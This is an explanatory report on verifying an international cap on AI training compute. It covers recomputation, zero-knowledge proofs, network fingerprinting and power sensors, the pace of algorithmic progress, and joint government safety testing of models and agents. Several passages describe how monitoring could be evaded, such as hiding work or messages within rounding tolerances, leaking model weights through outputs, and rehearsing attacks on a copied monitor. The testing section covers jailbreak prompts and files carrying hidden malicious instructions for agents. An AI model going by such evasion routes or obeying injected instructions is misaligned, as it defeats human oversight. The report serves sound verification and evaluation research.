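Random checks of records follow the same arithmetic as random checks of serial numbers in a chip count. If a share *f* of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 percent false and 300 checks, the chance is again about 95 percent.

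| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 96% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more samples for a large data centre than for a small one. Checking the samples also takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that checking 3,200 requests of average length to a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. A single AI chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do this in less than three hours.

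The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a forgery passes half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching a 1 percent violation, instead of 95 percent. The formula also measures cheating as a share of total computing, and a small share of an enormous data centre's computing can still be a large amount.

Cankaya's working paper uses a rule from cryptography: a party has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Applying the rule to Gan's game gives the same 32 percent threshold for the chance of detection as before.

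This rule applies to a state that wants to look compliant. Such a state risks more than an open attacker, who can try repeatedly, because one failed attempt may expose it. But it could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it found an attack that worked reliably.

### Recomputation in tests

Recomputation is useful only if an honest rerun gives the same result, but reruns on AI chips often appear to give different ones. The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they process together. Verifiers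 have therefore had to accept near matches, and a cheater could hide messages or extra work within the tolerated differences.

Cankaya tested whether the differences were random. He ran widely used, unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips, mostly with texts of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. This failed only for some models compressed into whole numbers, where the software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

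Of these conditions, only the batch size changes during ordinary use, so the prover would have to record just one extra whole number at each step, which adds almost no overhead. An earlier method made results identical at every batch size but slowed the work by about 20 percent. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since claimed to do the same with very little slowdown.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers. For one block of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning the same chips, which matters if export controls or mistrust prevent the two sides from using the same hardware.

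These measurements cover only inference on Nvidia hardware. The imitation program does not yet handle models that use only some of their weights for each token, called "mixture of experts" models, which include most frontier models. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose software that uses a predictable one.

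Rounding can also help expose secret work. If a prover slips an undeclared request into a batch, the batch size changes, and this often alters the last digits of the declared answers. But the effect disappeared in Cankaya's tests when the chips were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A state could exploit this unless the verifier had other evidence of what the chips were doing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows why exact matches matter. It uses the result of an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, in which approximate recomputation left less than 0.5 percent of the possible information in a model's output unexplained, or about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte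 model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and that the cheater controls all the output.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests reducing the unexplained share below 0.01 percent. On the same scale, smuggling out the model would then take about four and a half months. The essay also proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, before a secret run could save its progress elsewhere. Its untested guess is that either measure would make training infeasible with current methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way round it.

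### Monitoring devices that exist only on paper

The device that would fingerprint all of a data centre's traffic exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues call it a Secure Gateway Device and place it where the data centre's network connects to the outside world. Besides fingerprinting the content, it would overwrite the parts of each packet's header in which a sender could hide a message, using values drawn from random numbers that the two sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them to encode anything. It would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, to erase signals hidden in their timing.

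Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. This gap is less of a concern because other engineers have built hardware that performs the individual tasks at the higher speed. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Red teams would then need to test it, because a design that closes every known hidden channel may still have unknown ones.

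*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that might spare the verifier from examining individual jobs. Frontier training has to combine the work of thousands of chips, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers' questions separately. The paper calls this separation "compartmentalization" and argues that inference has it and frontier training necessarily lacks it. By checking that a data centre's work is compartmentalized, a verifier could rule out a large training run while customers' data and the developer's model stayed private.

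### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could prove, for example, that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, without seeing the weights or needing a sealed facility.

Researchers have built such proofs for models much smaller than frontier models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) gives these figures for earlier systems.

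| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass through a language model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

A frontier training run takes millions of steps and involves hundreds of billions of weights. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, a step that took one second would need almost six days of proving. The older proof systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

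Work since then has reduced some of the overhead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a whole generated answer at once, and a way to combine the proofs of many training steps into a single certificate. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a trained model, an auditor chooses test data, and the developer proves how well the model scores, without having to prove the training steps. This could confirm a claim about what a model can do, but it would not verify a compute cap, because a good score does not show how much compute the training used.

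Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying the training itself by combining proofs with sampling. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design before training. During the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while taps fingerprint the traffic between servers. The auditor picks a step and a few thousand numbers from it at random, and the developer reruns the step and proves that those numbers are correct. If 1 percent of the numbers in a step were wrong, 4,605 checks would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing all of them.

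This design could enforce a compute cap directly. The developer would declare a maximum before training, and each proof would add the FLOP used in that step to a running total. Once the total exceeded the maximum, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. The auditor would learn the model's approximate size and number of layers, but not the rest of its design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 percent, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the increase comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests with a small model on eight chips. The rest of the estimate is largely extrapolated. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems.

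They have therefore shown less than the word "possible" in their title implies. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors, for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof in the chips' own arithmetic, since VeriLoRA handles fine-tuning in another form. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The blueprint also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, any of which a state could use in a forbidden training run.

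### Power sensors and chip security features

Recomputation can confirm that declared jobs were genuine, but a data centre may also be running undeclared ones. Compute accounting looks for undeclared jobs by comparing the total computing done with the amount the declared jobs required. A verifier could put power sensors on the supply to each row of servers and measure how much electricity each kind of declared job needs. These sensors are simple to inspect and reveal little about the model.

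Suppose the 32,000-chip site draws 45 MW and its declared jobs account for 38 MW. The remaining 7 MW could power 5,000 chips at 1.4 kW each, enough to perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Even a 5 percent measurement error could hide about 1,600 chips and 5 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. Scher and Thiergart warn that comparing power use with declared jobs becomes difficult in a data centre that mixes old chips with more efficient new ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

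A state could also declare that it ran a job on inefficient software, run it on efficient software instead, and use the spare electricity for secret work. Exact recomputation could help catch this, since different software usually rounds results differently.

Security features built into chips could provide a more direct record. A chip can use its private key to sign a statement of what software it is running, and it can block software that the chip's maker has not approved. Shavit's snapshots would depend on both features. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt Caliptra, an openly published design for the part of a chip that provides these features. Outsiders can search the design for backdoors, but they cannot be sure that the factory followed it.

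Cankaya advises against relying on these features between rival states, because commercial companies are unlikely to convince anyone that they can resist their own or foreign governments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years from specification to use across whole data centres, and longer if rival states had to agree on the design.

### Six layers of evidence

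Baker and colleagues do not expect any one of these methods to be reliable enough. They propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that the layers are largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. For example, a state that extracts the keys from its chips still has to explain its network traffic and power use, and prevent the engineers who extracted the keys from disclosing it.

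If each of the six layers had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. If the state defeated all three technical layers, the other three would still have a 66 percent chance of exposing it.

The technical layers may be less independent than the argument requires, because all three are in buildings that the prover owns. A state that can get past the guards may be able to tamper with chips, cables and sensors on the same visit. None of them would detect anything at a data centre the verifier did not know about, where only human sources and intelligence could help.

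Baker and colleagues acknowledge that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers have done considerably more work on them. An agreement signed before then would depend heavily on people willing to talk and on what intelligence agencies can discover.

### Telling a fault from a violation

Data centres produce errors even when their operators are honest. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 32,000-chip site would have about 15 failures a day. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the checking software may also have flaws.

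The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation. But a cheat would have little to fear from being caught if the verifier accepted every claim of a malfunction. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

His working paper distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the prover cannot produce data that match a fingerprint, it has failed the check outright. If the data match but the recomputation gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the two sides' computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

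The accidental error rate can help separate faults from cheating. Suppose trials have shown that one honest record in 10,000 fails recomputation by accident, and the verifier checks 3,200 records a day. It would see at least one accidental failure on about 27 percent of days, or roughly 100 days a year. The parties could agree to investigate only when three or more records fail on the same day. Accidents alone would cause that once or twice a year. If the state falsified 0.1 percent of its records, it would trigger an investigation on 68 percent of days, and would have a 90 percent chance of triggering one within two days.

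A state could try to keep its cheating below the accidental error rate, but it would gain very little. If a site performs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, one ten-thousandth of that is only 10^22 FLOP. This calculation holds only if accidents are independent. One faulty software update could cause hundreds of failures in an afternoon, and the parties would need to recognise the pattern.

Cankaya argues that the parties should first test the system to learn its typical false alarms, then agree on a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, but the parties might first rerun the failed record on other machines, then check more records from the same servers, and finally let inspectors remove the hardware and question the staff. An accidental fault should usually disappear on other machines or be traceable to a broken part. Refusing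 a step would count against the prover, as it would in a financial audit.

The verifier could also abuse false alarms by making its computer disagree on purpose. The missing verdict would then reveal one bit of information about the prover's secret data. One bit is harmless, but thousands might not be, so Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate before the verifier comes under suspicion.

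## Does a cap on training compute still limit dangerous capability?

Even if a verifier could count a rival's chips and confirm what they had computed, a cap on training compute would be useful only if models trained below it were not dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds a second condition, that a dangerous model must require more chips than a state could gather unmonitored. Progress in AI is making both conditions less likely to hold.

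### The case for limiting compute

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists several bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips besides TSMC: three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that states could halt chip production if they failed to track new chips, because so few plants are involved. Finished models are much harder to contain because the weights of the leading open ones take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

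Training is also when a developer needs the most chips for one model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A limit on training can therefore stop a model before anyone can copy it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also argues for compute thresholds because compute correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) lists the compute thresholds that several governments have adopted, along with the draft agreement of November 2025.

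| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Report to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and red teaming |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Only the draft agreement caps training compute. The laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers have to report or test. A cap at the American level would also have been rather loose, since OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below that level.

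### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years (10^26 ÷ 3²). If it falls sixfold a year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after the same period.

The next table applies several rates to the earlier example, in which a state used 32,000 chips for 90 days. The last column gives the time until 16 chips, the draft agreement's monitoring threshold, could do the same job in 90 days.

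| Annual fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 6.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 4.2 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 125 | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 1.9 |

Even at the slowest rate, the site shrinks within two years to roughly the size that probably couldn't be detected using satellites and electricity data. Faster chips would shorten all these times.

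Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that capability equals *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated an average *k* of 0.168 by comparing large and small models from the same family, which share a training recipe, and found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. These estimates imply that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

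Their full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold annual fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, a difference they could not explain.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated more directly how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several capability levels, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper's forecast was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

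Some of those lines are based on very few models. The estimated rate was 2-fold at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress*, a critic blamed two large, inefficient models for the high result. The author removed them and still got a median of 16-fold, though the average dropped to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference.

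The two studies also measure different things. The MIRI author measured "catch-up", the fall in compute needed to match a capability somebody has already reached. Followers have an easier task than pioneers because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the pioneer's outputs. Ho and colleagues looked at progress among the leaders and tried to exclude models trained on such outputs.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. It attributes much of the gain to better data, and much of the rest to a few inventions that help more as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence that the benefit of such inventions grows with scale. In its experiments, the transformer,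 the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, but that figure comes from the price of running open models, so it is weaker evidence about training.

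For a treaty, whether developers are catching up to an existing capability or reaching a new one matters more than the exact rate. If some model already has the dangerous capability, the catch-up rate applies, and the cap may stop limiting that capability within two or three years. If no model has it yet, the cap blocks the first large training run and also leaves followers without a model to learn from.

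Frontier models would still improve under such a cap, but more slowly. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they estimate that models would improve by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), so the same gain would take nearly two years instead of one. The estimate may be too high if many inventions help only in larger runs. States would therefore benefit considerably more from a cap if they signed it before anyone had trained a dangerous model.

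### Capability from outside the main training run

The thresholds date from a period when most training compute went to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

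Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to problems. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 percent more compute than GPT-4o, the model on which it was probably based. Yet scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Under a rule that counted every operation in both stages of training, the total would have changed little. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that developers were increasing compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months, so it may no longer be a small addition.

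Part of o1's gain came from working longer on each answer, which uses more compute at inference. A developer can improve a finished model's results this way without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes an obligation on inference. Inspections may partly cover this gap. Barnett points out that a model that became dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference might need a large cluster that inspectors were already monitoring.

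Training can also be spread over distant sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every threshold in the table above using only sites too small to require registration. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the draft agreement's cap, and Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments to reach the higher figures. Spreading the work also wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips in total. Rahman therefore considers a chip register, combined with whistleblowers and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, a better defence than monitoring internet traffic.

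A small model can also learn from a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. Meta later distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Compute rules usually count only the small model's training, although most of what it learns depends on the compute already used to train the large one.

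States could agree to add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but inspectors would have to find out which teacher the developer had used. The EU AI Act does part of this by counting the compute that generates artificial training data. A cap would prevent distillation from any model too large to train legally, but it would do nothing about powerful models that already existed. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy of such a model.

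### Possible repairs

The most obvious fix is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's 2025 draft would let the treaty's administrators lower the limits on FLOP and cluster size immediately if delay would be dangerous, though a governing council could object. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. The administrators would have to choose these numbers without knowing whether the true rate was threefold or sixtyfold a year.

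Each reduction would also bring more laboratories and companies under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers would lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lost the ability to monitor known sites or track new chips. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a dangerous model.

States could instead limit the total number of chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production. Such a cap would limit reinforcement learning, inference and scattered training, which all need chips. It would take effect slowly, because the world already has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each were as fast as those in the worked example, they could perform about 630 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. The MIRI team expects old chips to wear out and become obsolete,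 but algorithmic progress would meanwhile make those still working more useful.

Rules on inference could cover models that already exist. Monitors might look for forbidden jobs, such as work on biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Barnett warns that enforcing such rules would mean monitoring even small clusters, because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a simpler adjustment, a score that adds weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. Regulators would still need to choose the weights and predict how much compute people would use for each answer after release.

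Limits on research would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes a compute cap. Rahman's model of the draft agreement assumes that its restrictions would slow algorithmic improvement to 50 percent a year. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 11 years to fall a hundredfold, compared with about two and a half years if algorithms improved sixfold a year. A compute cap alone would probably not slow progress that much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

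The draft would stop people in member states from funding, teaching or publishing banned research anywhere in the world, a far greater intrusion than counting chips. Inspectors could check compliance by interviewing researchers regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. But states that refuse to open military data centres to inspectors would probably refuse to open classified research programmes too, and interviews would achieve little if AI systems did the research.

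### Compute as a first filter

Some critics would give up fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cankaya makes a narrower criticism. He lists rules that the United States and China might want: developers keep their models' reasoning readable, deploy only approved systems, and prevent uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, provides little information about whether developers follow any of these rules. He therefore wants evidence about each workload.

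Cankaya is right about the rules on his list. For an agreement that only limits the size of training runs, the verifier needs to know the total, although detailed records may still be necessary to show that the total is true. Scher and Thiergart used such a limit in their analysis as a stand-in. They would prefer to restrict dangerous systems directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case, but they thought AI safety science was too undeveloped to define such a rule.

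Defenders of compute thresholds usually propose them as a way to select models for further scrutiny, which requires a less accurate measure of risk than a cap does. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute as an initial filter and accepts that it measures risk imperfectly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which regulators test every model above a certain size and restrict only those the tests show to be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also discusses filters based on a company's revenue or spending, which would not depend on how the company divides its compute between training and inference.

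Setting the threshold too low does less harm with a filter than with a cap, because a harmless model above the threshold has to be tested but is not banned. States could therefore set a filter well below the level at which they would accept a ban. Neither measure would catch a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

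## What have governments learned from testing AI models together?

If states use compute only to choose which models to test, they will need test results that other states can trust. Allied governments have been comparing their tests since 2024. They have sometimes got noticeably different results, even when they asked the same model the same questions and had no reason to mislead each other.

### The International Network

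Most of this joint testing comes from the International Network, a group of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

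China is not a member. The United States helped lead the first of the Network's three joint exercises, but the reports on the other two list only the remaining nine members. (Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, without naming them.) The reports do not explain the American absence. The United States remained in the Network. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and part of the third exercise used code from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

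American officials have their own aims for the group. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists them as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The last aim makes it hard to imagine China joining soon.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Languages | Who ran the tests |
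|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14 in one benchmark | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 10 | Singapore, with repeat tests by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
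| Agents: cyberattack, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | 119 tasks | English | UK, EU and Australia |

### The pilot: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began by running some fairly easy tests on an open model from Meta. The model could already answer most of the questions, but this was acceptable because the institutes wanted to compare their methods. Their teams met weekly during October and November 2024, and Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results.

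On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one. It scored 94.8 percent in the British test.

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. If the cutoff comes just before the answer, a correct solution is marked wrong. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

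SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes unanswerable questions and is scored by how closely the answers match the correct ones. The teams' results differed because the American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

| Team | SQuAD2.0 score |
|---|---|
| United States | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 77.5 |
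| United Kingdom | 73.3 |

The teams' scores differed because they had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's ability, not because any team had made a mistake. But if a treaty had restricted any model scoring above 80, only the American result of the three would have triggered the restriction.

The US team also tested the model in 14 languages on the MMMLU benchmark. It did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked reasoning only in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and they tried this in the next exercise.

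### The multilingual exercise: translation and grading

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models' safeguards work equally well in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore led the exercise and ran two open models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

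The English set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other languages, but did not translate the full set into every language. Three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave consistent results, and the reported results then came from one run per language.

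On average, human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Acceptability rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, one model's acceptability rate in English was about 14 percent below its best rate in another language.

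A third AI model, used as an automated judge, graded the same answers. Its grades differed from the human grades on more than 5 percent of the answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The automated judge's most common error was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the typical gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. A government that relied on the automated grades alone might therefore have missed a weakness.

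Translation caused problems that better grading could not fix. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test respect for the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so the same answer could infringe copyright in one country but not in another. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, although this makes it harder to be sure that two countries are asking the same question.

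### The agent exercise: refusals, failures and faulty tests

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and act using software tools, for instance by reading files or sending email. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The Network released a summary in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

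For the fraud and leak tests, the members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tools were simulated, so a fraudulent payment moved no real money. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests where a file contained hidden malicious instructions, or where a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

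An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it, but refusing an innocent task counted as a failure. On average across languages, the larger model, Model A, passed 46 percent of the tasks and Model B passed 23 percent. Both did considerably worse than the chat models in the previous exercise, but this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe, because the models and tasks were different.

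Chance could explain some of the differences between languages. Model A passed 57.1 percent of the tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi, each in a single run. With 156 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. To reduce that to 2 points, the testers would have needed about 2,400 tasks.

Canada's analysis of the Farsi results also found that an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. Model B was better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following any instructions in Farsi. When the agents began something harmful, they often finished it in English but got only partway in Farsi. The Canadian team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, so a weak model's passing result may be little evidence that its successor is safe.

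Two automated judges disagreed with the human graders even more often than the judge in the chat exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement of about 23 percent for one judge and 28 percent for the other. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

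The measured pass rate depends on the direction of these errors as well as their number. Suppose an agent truly passes 46 percent of its tasks and a judge is wrong about 23 percent of them. If every error is lenient, the measured pass rate is 69 percent. If half are lenient and half are strict, it is the correct 46 percent, even though many individual tasks are graded wrongly.

Human graders also disagreed, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some forced every result into a pass or a fail, while others used "not applicable" more freely. Perhaps for this reason, Model A's English score is 60 percent in the French chapter and 57.1 percent in the Canadian one. The organisers had learned from the previous exercise to keep the automated verdicts off the human graders' main sheet, because seeing them might influence their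 grading.

The cyberattack tests used puzzles in which an agent searches a small computer system for a hidden string of text. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models ten times on each of 119 puzzles. The models succeeded in about 68 and 57 percent of attempts on an easier set called Intercode, but about 11 and 8 percent on a professional-level set called Cybench.

The testers then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool had no significant effect on the success rate in the main statistical analysis. But raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39 percent. Model F's score was largely unaffected.

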